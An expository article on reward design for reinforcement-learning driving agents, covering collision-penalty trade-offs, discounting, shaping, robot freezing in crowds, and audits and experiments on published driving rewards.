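A clean drive scored higher than sitting still, because each step onto new road earned a net 0.4 and each step of sitting still lost 1. The PPO agent learned to drive under the same reward. Wu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the deep Q-network's short-sighted search, which makes it a failure of learning. The rules made the problem worse because an episode ended once the total reward fell to −400, so the penalty for sitting still was always smaller than the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

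### Getting the car moving again

Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision penalty gradually during training, starting with a policy that already drives well enough, or using other reward shaping that the designer keeps separate from the true reward.

A good starting policy might come from human demonstrations or a hand-written controller, but either takes work to produce. The policy also has to be safe enough for the penalty in use. With C = 10, a policy that crashes on 5 per cent of trips still earns more by driving than by parking. With C = 100,000, even a policy that crashes once in a thousand trips averages about −99 per trip and would score higher by parking. A starting policy that scored higher by driving under the true penalty would need almost no further training in safety.

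Gradually raising the penalty avoids this requirement. For each crash rate, the table gives the penalty below which driving still beats parking when R = 1.

| Share of trips that end in a crash | Penalty below which driving pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 99.5 |
| 0.1% | 999.5 |
| 0.001% | 99,999.5 |

The designer has to keep the penalty below the right-hand figure while the crash rate falls. If the penalty rises too quickly, the car goes back to parking, and if it rises too slowly, the agent spends much of its training on a reward that still favours driving with far more crashes than anyone wants. The crash rate also becomes harder to measure as it falls. At one crash in 100,000 trips, a batch of 1,000 trips has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a crash. Driving would look perfectly safe in most batches, while the occasional batch with a crash would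 have an average reward of about −99 per trip.

Once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer originally specified. Knox and colleagues keep that value fixed because it describes the task rather than the learner's current ability.

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies throughout training, so it cannot lift a beginner's return above that of a parked car. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and a beginner whose return was 8.45 lower than a parked car's is still 8.45 behind. Shaping can give the agent earlier feedback about which actions bring it closer to the destination, so it may learn to drive before it learns to stop, but this is not guaranteed.

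Designers often use a blunter method and penalise the agent for standing still. *SceneFactory* (2026), which describes a driving simulator, subtracts 0.05 from the reward at every step in which a vehicle moves at less than one metre per second, to discourage "learning to stop and wait". A collision subtracts 6 and removes the vehicle from the road. On these two terms alone, a vehicle that waits for more than 120 steps loses more reward than it would in a collision, even if it has a good reason to wait.

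*Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) applies a constant penalty to a simulated vessel, which could otherwise stop at a safe spot and receive zero reward. The paper sets the penalty so that a vessel on the correct course, with no obstacles nearby, receives a net reward of zero at a tenth of its top speed. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead gives its simulated car a minimum speed above zero, noting that standing still is an excellent way to avoid collisions. This prevents the car from standing still, but a real car has to be able to stop.

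### Discounting can push either way

The break-even formula so far ignores discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step shrinks distant rewards to almost nothing. This can make the car drive more timidly or more recklessly, depending on when the designer rewards progress.

Suppose a trip takes one minute, any crash happens 30 seconds in, and the collision penalty is 10. If the only reward is 1 point on arrival, discounting reduces its value at departure to 0.0024, but reduces the penalty only to 0.49. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked only if the car crashes on fewer than about 0.5 per cent of trips. Without discounting, the limit would be 9.1 per cent.

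If the designer instead spreads the same point evenly along the route, the rewards for a full trip are worth 0.166 at departure, and those for the first half are worth 0.158. Most of that value therefore comes before the crash. This raises the break-even crash rate to about 33 per cent, nearly 70 times the rate when the designer gives the whole point on arrival.

A designer who checks the reward without discounting and then trains with a discount factor of 0.99 may be training for a very different trade-off. A larger collision penalty would correct the discounted version but make the undiscounted one even more overcautious.

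### Leaving early and staying late

A crash usually ends the episode, which in itself affects what the agent learns. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agile driving, explains this effect in Q-learning, which scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. When a collision ends the episode, the algorithm drops the discounted future value, so everything after the crash counts as zero.

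Ending a trip early acts as an extra penalty if the rest of the trip would have earned positive rewards. The break-even formula contains R/2 as well as C because a car that crashes loses the second half of its progress reward. But when the rest of the trip would have brought mostly penalties, ending it lets the car avoid them, as happened with the car behind the broken-down lorry.

The same incentive can arise on an open road. Suppose a trip takes 1,000 steps, and the agent receives −0.01 per step, +1 for arriving and −5 for crashing. Without discounting, a completed trip returns 1 − 10 = −9 and an immediate crash returns about −5, so the agent does better by crashing as soon as it can. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties total at most 1 point when valued at departure, so completing the trip returns more than crashing immediately.

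*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a collapse that fits this pattern. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars and received a constant penalty at each step. In preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode, the policy without an added safety term reached a collision rate of 100 per cent. The arm may have collided to avoid further step penalties, but this is only one possible explanation. The paper describes the result as a failure to learn and does not attribute it to the step penalty. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar and continue, with a penalty for each step inside it.

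Driving simulators differ in whether a collision ends a driver's run. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives each simulated driver a random collision weight between 0 and 1, and a collision with another vehicle ends the run only if the weight is at least 0.5. Drivers with weights of 0.49 and 0.5 therefore receive almost the same penalty, but only the first can go on earning rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a vehicle where it crashed but keeps it in the simulation. If per-step penalties continue to apply, the vehicle can't escape them by crashing.

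A steady bonus can encourage an agent to prolong an episode, which is the opposite of a steady penalty's effect. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists a small reward for every collision-free time step among published reward terms. Suppose this bonus is 0.01, arriving earns 1 point, and an episode can last up to 1,000 steps. A car that stays parked for the whole episode collects 10 points, while a car that completes its trip in 200 steps collects 3, 2 from bonuses and 1 for arriving.

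Even a bonus for moving can encourage excessive caution if it ignores speed. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early motorway reward that gave a bonus for every second the car was moving. The agent learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative, because crawling brought the same bonus per second as driving at the speed of traffic. The final design rewarded high speed.

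Changing the sign of the step reward can reverse the best policy even when nothing else changes. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test task in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. If every step gives a reward of 1, the best policy is to keep moving back and forth. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes each step worth −1, and the best policy is then to end the episode immediately.

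When a crash can cut an episode short, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Farama's documentation for highway-env states that it does not, which is true when every policy's episodes last equally long. The same page bans negative rewards, a rule that would be unnecessary if shifts never mattered.

Both biases appear in experiments on imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations and the algorithm has to construct a reward from them. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that common versions implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared rewards that were always positive, always negative or able to take either sign. With positive rewards, agents stayed until the time limit and failed every task. Negative rewards worked well in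 tasks that ended only on success. In the GoToDoor task, which could also end without success, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) advises designers to consider how an episode can end before choosing between a bonus and a penalty. A bonus for keeping to the lane gives the agent a reason to prolong the trip, while a penalty for leaving the lane gives it a reason to end the trip early, even though the two may sound equivalent.

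### Robots that freeze in crowds

A vehicle can also stand still because it mispredicts what other people will do. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, and it can affect planners that use no reinforcement learning. Trautman (2013) describes how it arises in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, which develops work he published with Andreas Krause in 2010. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists.

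Uncertainty seems the obvious cause of freezing. A simple planner predicts that each pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction, and adds a margin for error around the predicted position. The margin grows the further ahead the planner predicts. In a crowd, the margins soon merge and leave no gap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Planning for the worst that each person could do creates a similar problem, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

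Trautman argues that the main cause of robots stopping in crowds is that their planners ignore how people would respond to them, rather than uncertainty about where people will go. Even if the robot knew each person's path exactly, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, but a planner that ignores this response cannot find the gaps that would open as the robot approached.

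He tested this in a university dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs. At densities approaching one person per square metre, a robot that expected people to cooperate performed about as well as one that a human steered by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Ignoring cooperation made the robot both more dangerous and less efficient, partly because it made wide evasive manoeuvres. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes the same two failures in cars that predict traffic first and plan afterwards.

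*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving experiment that comes close to isolating the role of prediction, using several versions of a planner with the same prediction model and planning method. One version predicted the other cars' movements without regard to its own plan, while another predicted how they would respond to each manoeuvre it might make, such as edging into a gap.

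The responsive version merged into an adjacent lane in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 37.5 per cent for the other version. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it deadlocked in 5 per cent of runs instead of 15 per cent. The samples are small, and with the 20 runs reported for each scenario, the deadlock rates amount to one run against three. The 37.5 per cent merge rate cannot come from exactly 20 runs, since that would be 7.5 merges. Still, the result suggests that better predictions can reduce hesitation without lowering the collision penalty.

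Expecting too much cooperation is also dangerous. When the cars had to merge from a slip road, three other versions that took some account of the car's own plan crashed in 15 to 25 per cent of runs, because they overestimated how likely other drivers were to yield. The full version had no crashes, and the version that ignored the car's influence on other drivers crashed in 10 per cent.

### Telling the causes apart

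Some caution is correct. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. If a passenger accepts a risk of one crash in 100,000 trips and ice raises it to one in 10,000, the car should stay at home. Sound caution does not necessarily need its own reward term. According to Farama's documentation, keeping a safe distance is worthwhile because the car ahead might brake at any time, so an agent can learn to do it from the collision penalty alone.

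Suppose a simulated car has waited for a minute to turn left across oncoming traffic. To check whether waiting was right, an observer could have a skilled human or a well-tested script take over from the same starting position many times. If the substitute makes the turn without crashing more often than people would accept, the car was too cautious; otherwise, it was right to wait.

The earlier comparison of returns then applies, using the discount factor from training. If waiting has a higher return than skilled driving under the car's own reward, the collision penalty may be too high, or a steady bonus may be rewarding the car for waiting. If skilled driving has the higher return, the problem is in the car's training or its predictions.

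The observer can separate these two by keeping the reward fixed and changing the predictions, as Mustafa and colleagues did. If the car now turns safely, its old predictions had kept it from doing so. Many trained policies have no separate prediction module to replace, but the observer can test them on an empty road instead. A car that stays parked there cannot be waiting for other traffic, while one that sets off has learned to move but may still have had too little practice at turning across traffic.

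The observer can also vary the actual danger, for instance by widening the gaps between oncoming cars or making the road icy. A sensible driver turns sooner when the gaps are wide and waits longer on ice, but a car that has learned only to stay put will wait in every case.

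## What audits of published driving rewards found

A designer can catch some faults in a driving reward before training by calculating on paper the return it gives for a few simple trips, whereas finding out why a trained car will not move takes many test drives. Knox and colleagues did these calculations for published driving rewards in an audit they released in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

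The researchers behind one audit gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end an episode.

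The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one trip is better than another, but the worse trip has the higher return.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the crash rate at which driving stops paying is far from what people would accept.
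4. Loopholes: a trained policy behaves badly in a way that raises its return.
5. Missing outcomes: the reward omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort, so the agent has no reason to care about it.
6. Double counting: two terms measure the same outcome. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs, for example, both cover damage to the car.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well.
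8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out part of the problem that the agent had to solve.

### Hints in most of the rewards

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, four did not, and two were arguable. One of the arguable papers rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane. Some US states require this by law, so whether the term was a hint or a real objective depended on where the car was driving.

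Some of the 13 papers rewarded cars for overtaking or for staying far from other vehicles. Others penalised changing lanes, leaving the lane centre, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. In a paper on a racing game, the designers acknowledged that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

A reward term for a real objective can also discourage good driving, as when a penalty for fuel use gives the agent a reason not to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues do not regard this as the same fault. Fuel costs somebody money, and people want the agent to weigh that against the risk of a crash. With correct weights, the fuel penalty would be negligible next to the crash penalty. By contrast, an agent that collects more reward for staying in the lane centre at the expense of everything else has made the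 drive worse.

### Shaping with a guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell published the proof behind potential-based shaping in 1999. If Φ is the potential of a state, the agent receives this extra reward at each step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The proof is a matter of adding up. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are:

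[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels the same way except that of the final state, which the designer sets to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy can't influence where the trip starts, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

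Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 2 in the parking bay, 6 at the halfway point and 0 once the episode has ended. Three very different trips collect the same total:

- The car drives to the halfway point in one step and the episode ends on the next, through arrival or a crash. The extra rewards are 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and 0 − 6 = −6. After discounting, they total 3.4 − 5.4 = −2.
- The car never leaves the bay. It receives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every step, which also adds up to −2 after discounting.
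- The car drives to the halfway point, returns to the bay and stays there. It receives 3.4, then −4.2, then −0.2 at every later step. The discounted total is again −2.

The guarantee depends on subtracting 6 on the last step, even for a car that arrives. If the designer forgot to reset the potential after a crash and left it at 6, a car that crashed at the halfway point would total 2.86 instead of −2, and the hint would act as a bonus for crashing.

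Ad hoc shaping changes the returns of different policies by different amounts. A motorway reward from 2019 adds 0.5 for each overtake, subtracts 0.25 for each lane change and subtracts 10 for a collision. If each overtake takes one lane change, 40 overtakes offset one collision. Knox and colleagues estimated from the published results that the car overtook 17 times per kilometre, so it could offset a collision in less than two and a half kilometres. A car that stayed in its lane behind steady traffic would receive zero reward from these terms.

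Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, which adds hints to the reward to guide learning. None of the eight separated these hints from the reward for the task itself, and none discussed whether the hints could change which policy is best.

### A crash against a parked car

To check ordering, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. The table gives the undiscounted returns for both cases and for completing the trip.

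| Task and year | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout in CARLA, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
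| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. Only the junction and the crowd rewards have the order right. (For the crowd reward, the audit prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Its own formula gives about −2,342, and its later results fit that figure.)

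The usual cause is a reward for speed or distance that accumulates at every step, combined with a collision penalty that applies only once. In the roundabout task, a car travelling at five metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of driving offsets the penalty.

These returns depend on many assumptions about speeds and distances. For the motorway, the paper's first author did not know how long a time step lasted, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second. At one step per second, the crash would still return about 15 points and the parked car 0. Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards do not apply to the racing game, which makes it a weaker case. Without it, the count is six of eight.

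In every row, completing the trip has the highest return of the three outcomes, so none of these rewards makes crashing the best policy when the car can drive safely. The wrong order of the other two matters when the car can't drive safely, for instance early in training or in weather too dangerous for driving.

### The CARLA reward by hand

The 2017 entry comes from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained a driving agent with a reward of five terms:

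- plus 1 for each metre gained towards the destination;
- plus 0.05 for each km/h of added speed;
- minus 0.00002 for each unit of added collision damage;
- minus 2 times any increase in the share of the car that is over the pavement;
- minus 2 times any increase in the share of the car that is over the opposite lane.

The weight on collisions looks far too small, though its effect depends on how damage is measured. The paper gives a range of 0 to 1 for the pavement and lane terms but no range or unit for collision damage. Knox and colleagues assumed that damage also runs from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, the reward penalizes wrecking the car only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, which can hardly have been intended.

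The simulator's later documentation suggests a different interpretation. According to CARLA's *Measurements*, the collision value adds up the force of each impact in kilogram-metres per second. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops dead would register about 25,000 and receive a penalty of half a point. This may not settle what the 2017 formula meant because, according to CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018), the simulator was only then switching to standard units throughout.

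Now take a one-kilometre trip that ends in such a crash at the halfway point, with the car entirely in the opposite lane:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| 500 metres gained | +500 |
| Speed up from 0 to 60 km/h | +3 |
| Collision damage of 25,000 | −0.5 |
| No overlap with the pavement | 0 |
| Car fully in the opposite lane | −2 |
| Total | 500.5 |

A parked car scores 0 on every term, so the crash scores about 500 points higher, almost exactly as in the audit. If the 2017 simulator had measured impacts in centimetres instead of metres, the penalty would have been 50 points and the crash would still have scored about 450 points higher. The damage reading would have to be about a thousand times larger than in standard units for the parked car to score higher.

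Discounting doesn't fix the reward either. When Knox and colleagues asked the paper's first author about the discount factor, he thought it was likely 0.99 per tenth of a second. With that factor, the drive that crashes is worth roughly 160 points at departure.

The formula also scores only changes, so a car that mounts the pavement loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves, however far it drove there. Without discounting, the excursion doesn't affect the total score. The speed term works in the same way, so it effectively rewards the speed at which the trip ends. A car that reaches the destination at 60 km/h scores 3 points more than one that stops there. Since a crash halfway lowers the score by about 502 points compared with a completed trip, arriving at 60 km/h gives a higher average score even if it causes such a crash on up to six trips in a thousand.

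These terms resemble potential-based shaping, with speed and lane position as the potential. However, the formula does not discount the later state's potential or set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not apply.

### Safer than a drunk teenager

The risk-tolerance check uses the break-even calculation from the discussion of parked cars to find how far a car must drive per collision for driving to score as well as parking. Seven of the nine rewards have no break-even point, because even driving that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than parking. The break-even distance is 110 metres per collision for the junction reward and 1.02 kilometres for the crowd reward.

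For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. They took US statistics on police-reported crashes for that age group and applied a published estimate that a blood alcohol level over the legal limit multiplies the risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager would drive about 2,000 kilometres per collision.

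The comparison is rough because the crowd-driving car averaged under 5 km/h among pedestrians, where a collision may be a nudge that nobody would report to the police. Its collision penalty also rises with the square of the speed. But even for a crash at 30 km/h, the break-even distance would be about 32 kilometres, far enough below 2,000 to leave plenty of room for error in the estimates.

### Whether leniency helps the learner

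A realistic penalty may lead an agent to learn early in training to stay parked, and a designer might defend such low penalties as a way to prevent this. Knox and colleagues accept that the risk exists, but they argue that the reward should describe the task, so leniency belongs in a temporary shaping term, such as the gradually rising penalty discussed earlier.

The argument about what the reward should specify is sound, but the audit includes no training runs. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from stricter rewards, so in 2021 their advice was plausible but had not been tested in a driving experiment. They also suspect that the papers they studied used low penalties and hints partly because it was difficult to get agents to explore.

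### Tuning until it works

All eight of the research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error.

Trial-and-error tuning may explain why the auditors found no blatant loopholes, such as cars driving in circles. A designer who watches the agent will notice circling and change the reward. Less visible faults can survive, and the tuned reward may suit only the learning algorithm and training time used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the trial ones, and so use the final reward under conditions that nobody tested. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward has been fitted to one of them.

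Two kinds of trial and error pass the check. A designer may tune hints that are kept separate from the task reward, and may correct the task reward after the agent's behaviour reveals a forgotten objective. Reducing the penalty for a crash to speed up learning does not pass. Later studies of reward designers examine how trial and error affects the resulting rewards.

### Pricing everything in money

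Knox and colleagues propose pricing every outcome in money, so that the designer could add the terms without weights. The return of a trip would then be the expected net gain to everybody it affects, including pedestrians and other drivers. Reinforcement learning already uses money in this way for trading shares and collecting taxes, where profit is the goal.

For example, the official US value of a statistical life is 11.6 million dollars. If a passenger values time at 20 dollars an hour and a riskier route saves five minutes, the time saved is worth 1.67 dollars. The route is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about a one in seven million chance of a death. The designer no longer has to guess a ratio between safety and progress, although somebody still had to set both dollar values.

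Progress is hard to value. One measure is the share of the route completed, but it gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips and completes the others. Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second taxi. The value of a partial trip depends on what the passenger can do at the drop-off point, and the loss from a failed trip depends on the trip's purpose, which the car will seldom know. A passenger going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more than one going for a snack.

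Legal penalties vary by region, so designers would have to encode them separately for each one. The reward's penalty for an offence should also include the cost to the police and the courts, but not harm that the collision term already covers.

Surveying passengers after every ride would annoy them and produce biased answers. Whether they use the service again might be a better measure of their experience. It could reflect a passenger's fright when the car brakes late but safely, which no collision term would capture.

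Prices based on what people are willing to pay also favor the rich, who can pay more. A fleet that used individual prices would give a wealthy passenger's minute more weight than a poor pedestrian's. Using a single official value per life avoids this for deaths, and a designer would need to set similar single values for time and comfort.

### A second look in 2024, and newer rewards

Abouelazm and colleagues surveyed a wider set of driving rewards three years after the audit and reported similar weaknesses. Nine papers left out comfort. Two papers penalised hard braking, a penalty that can conflict with safety. No paper adjusted its reward to the driving context, and the reviewers found that designers consistently ignored fuel and other costs. Some progress terms rewarded speed in any direction, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination.

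The review covers at least seven of the 19 papers in the audit, including the CARLA paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It also uses a different method, sorting and criticising the terms of each reward without calculating returns for whole trips.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers simply add their reward terms together, and they object that this gives safety and progress the same weight. The weights are equal only in form, because the sizes of the terms also set the trade-off. If a reward gives 60 points per step for driving at 60 km/h and subtracts 100 for a crash, a crash cancels out less than two steps of driving. Explicit weights would only make such a trade-off easier to see.

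They describe the eight checks as the only framework they found for validating driving rewards, but say some are hard to apply. They consider it impractical to search for unintended incentives by hand in a task as complex as driving, so they want automatic tools, perhaps starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Their objection applies more to that search than to comparing a crash with a parked car, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

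Six of the rewards from 2025 and 2026 described earlier suggest that the old habits persist, though they are a small, unsystematic sample and not a new audit. Four of them clearly contain hints about lane position, following distance or speed: *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models*, *Beyond Policy Support*, *SceneFactory* and the comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework*.

*SceneFactory* also wrongly favors a crash over a long wait, since its penalties for waiting add up to more than its penalty for a collision. The fuller reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* looks much stricter. It weights a collision 120,000 times as heavily as a time step, so if both terms have a size of one, the time penalty alone would almost never make a crash the better option.

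*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning* used trial and error to design its reward, switching to rewarding high speed after the agent crawled under the first reward. Knox and colleagues might accept this change, since the crawling showed that the first reward left out something the designers wanted.

The hints in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* are at least easy to identify, because they are never given on the same step as the reward for the outcome. Hints were not easy to identify in the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

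### The agent trained on the CARLA reward

The calculation implies that, under the 2017 reward, an agent should prefer crashing to staying parked. It can't predict how the trained agent will drive, because that also depends on the learning algorithm, the amount of training and what the agent can perceive.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agent for ten million steps, equal to about 12 days of driving, and it did not stay parked. In the town and weather conditions used for training, it completed 89 per cent of trips straight down an empty road but only 7 per cent of longer trips in traffic. On the longer trips, it hit a fixed object every 0.42 kilometres on average and another car every 0.58 kilometres. A second agent, trained to imitate recorded drives, completed 83 per cent of the same trips and averaged 5.38 kilometres between collisions with fixed objects and 3.26 kilometres between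 collisions with other cars.

Most of the agent's failure seems to come from the learning process rather than the tiny collision penalty. A completed trip returns about twice as much as a crash halfway, so careful driving would have earned much more than what the agent did. The paper does not report returns, but the imitating agent would very probably have scored higher under this reward, even though it was not trained on it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues offer explanations of this kind: they could not run a long search for good training settings, city driving is harder to perceive than the mazes and games on which the algorithm had succeeded, and they had artificially varied the training images only for the imitating agent.

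The agent hit pedestrians less often than the formula suggests it would, going 17.8 kilometres between collisions with them, compared with 6.35 for the imitating agent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues think the large negative reward for hitting pedestrians could explain this, but their formula has no separate term for pedestrians. In standard units, hitting a 75-kilogram person at 60 km/h would reduce the reward by about a fortieth of a point. Either the simulator's old units made the penalty far larger, or the agent avoided pedestrians for some other reason. The simulated pedestrians were also programmed to try to avoid cars.

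The low penalty may still have contributed to the crashes with cars and walls, since it gave the agent little reason to avoid them beyond the lost progress. Measuring that contribution would require training a second agent with only the collision term changed.

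## What controlled training experiments found

In a controlled experiment on rewards, researchers train several agents on the same task, with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice, changing only the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, for example, trains two identically designed networks with PPO, one under a simple reward and one under a complex one. Researchers usually repeat each run from several random starting points, called *seeds*, to see how much of a difference could be due to chance.

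### Three side conditions and 343 failures

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good weights as the number of conditions grows. Their agent receives 1 point for reaching a green tile in a small arena with patches of lava, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer to the tile. They then added up to three side conditions: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off the lava 99 per cent of the time, and keep energy above a minimum level 99 per cent of the time.

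Each step that breaks a condition brings a penalty, and each condition's penalty has its own weight. The researchers tried seven weights per penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination, which took 7 training runs for one condition, 49 for two and 343 for three. Each run lasted three million steps and was followed by a test of 1,000 episodes.

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile. All seven weights produced an agent that met this condition, and with many of the weights between 0.1 and 2, the agent also navigated well. Avoiding lava interferes much more, because the lava is often in the way. With both conditions, only two of the 49 runs produced an agent that met them and still navigated well. The weights for looking away and for lava were 0.1 and 2 in one run, and 0.25 and 1 in the other. With all three conditions, none of the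 343 runs succeeded.

If the energy penalty had been harmless, each of the two good pairs should have worked with all seven energy weights, giving 14 successes. There were only two, so adding this third penalty probably made the problem harder. However, the researchers trained only one agent per combination, so the two successes may have been partly luck.

Weights that the grid did not test might still work. Neighbouring values in the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, and a good compromise can need much finer tuning. A grid this coarse would probably miss a range of weights as narrow as the one that selected Careful when its safety score was 6.1.

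A constrained method in the same paper later met all three conditions and two more, so the failures don't show that the conditions conflict, either. That method trained for ten million steps instead of three million, so the agents in the grid may just have needed more training.

The learning settings may also have contributed. Roy and colleagues used the soft actor-critic algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9 in this arena. At that rate, reaching a tile 22 steps away is worth only a tenth of a point, while a single step on lava can subtract up to 10 points immediately. A higher discount factor or a different algorithm might have produced more successes with the same weights.

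The experiment does show what a designer with this algorithm and training budget would have faced. Each extra condition multiplies the number of runs by seven, so a full grid for five conditions would take 16,807 runs.

### A reward that describes how to drive

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early driving agents learned from simple rewards, such as a reward for forward speed with the episode ending after any infraction, but only on roads without other traffic. When researchers added other cars, they reported that simple rewards gave the agent too little guidance, so they turned to rewards that score, at every step, how closely the car matches a prescribed way of driving.

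Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, built the reward that later work in CARLA copied. It has three terms:

- Desired speed: the car earns 1 point per step at the desired speed and less if it is faster or slower. The desired speed is 40 km/h on a clear road and falls to zero as the car nears a red light or an obstacle.
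- Desired position: the car loses nothing in the middle of the lane and 1 point at two metres from it. Beyond two metres the episode ends.
- Desired rotation: the car loses reward when it points away from the direction of the route.

The first version of the reward had only speed and position terms, and the trained agents weaved from side to side. Weaving reduced their reward very little, because a car that drifts 20 centimetres to each side loses at most a tenth of a point per step, while the speed term gives up to 1 point. Toromanoff and colleagues added the rotation term to stop the weaving.

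When they later took the rotation term back out, the car's average angle to the road rose from 0.84 to 1.39 degrees, and it crossed 65 per cent of the intersections in the test instead of 76 per cent. But the agents weaved even more, at 1.64 degrees, when all three terms were in place and the policy chose changes in the steering angle instead of the angle itself. Weaving can therefore come from how the actions are defined as well as from the reward.

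In another test, the researchers fixed the desired speed at 40 km/h everywhere. The agent then had to learn when to brake solely from the 1-point penalty for a collision or red-light violation and the end of the episode that followed. It passed only 31 per cent of traffic lights legally, compared with 98 per cent for the agent with the full reward. The lights were green about 25 per cent of the time, so the agent did little better than if it had ignored them. It also avoided only 42 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 82 per cent for the agent with the full reward.

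Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that the speed term is important for learning to brake. However, their test replaced useful guidance with harmful guidance, because the fixed version rewarded the car for approaching a red light or a pedestrian at 40 km/h. A fairer test would have removed the speed term near lights and obstacles and rewarded only progress, to see whether the agent could learn to brake without guidance.

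*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced an agent called Roach, which learned with PPO from a similar reward. Its speed term is:

speed reward = 1 − |speed − desired speed| / 6

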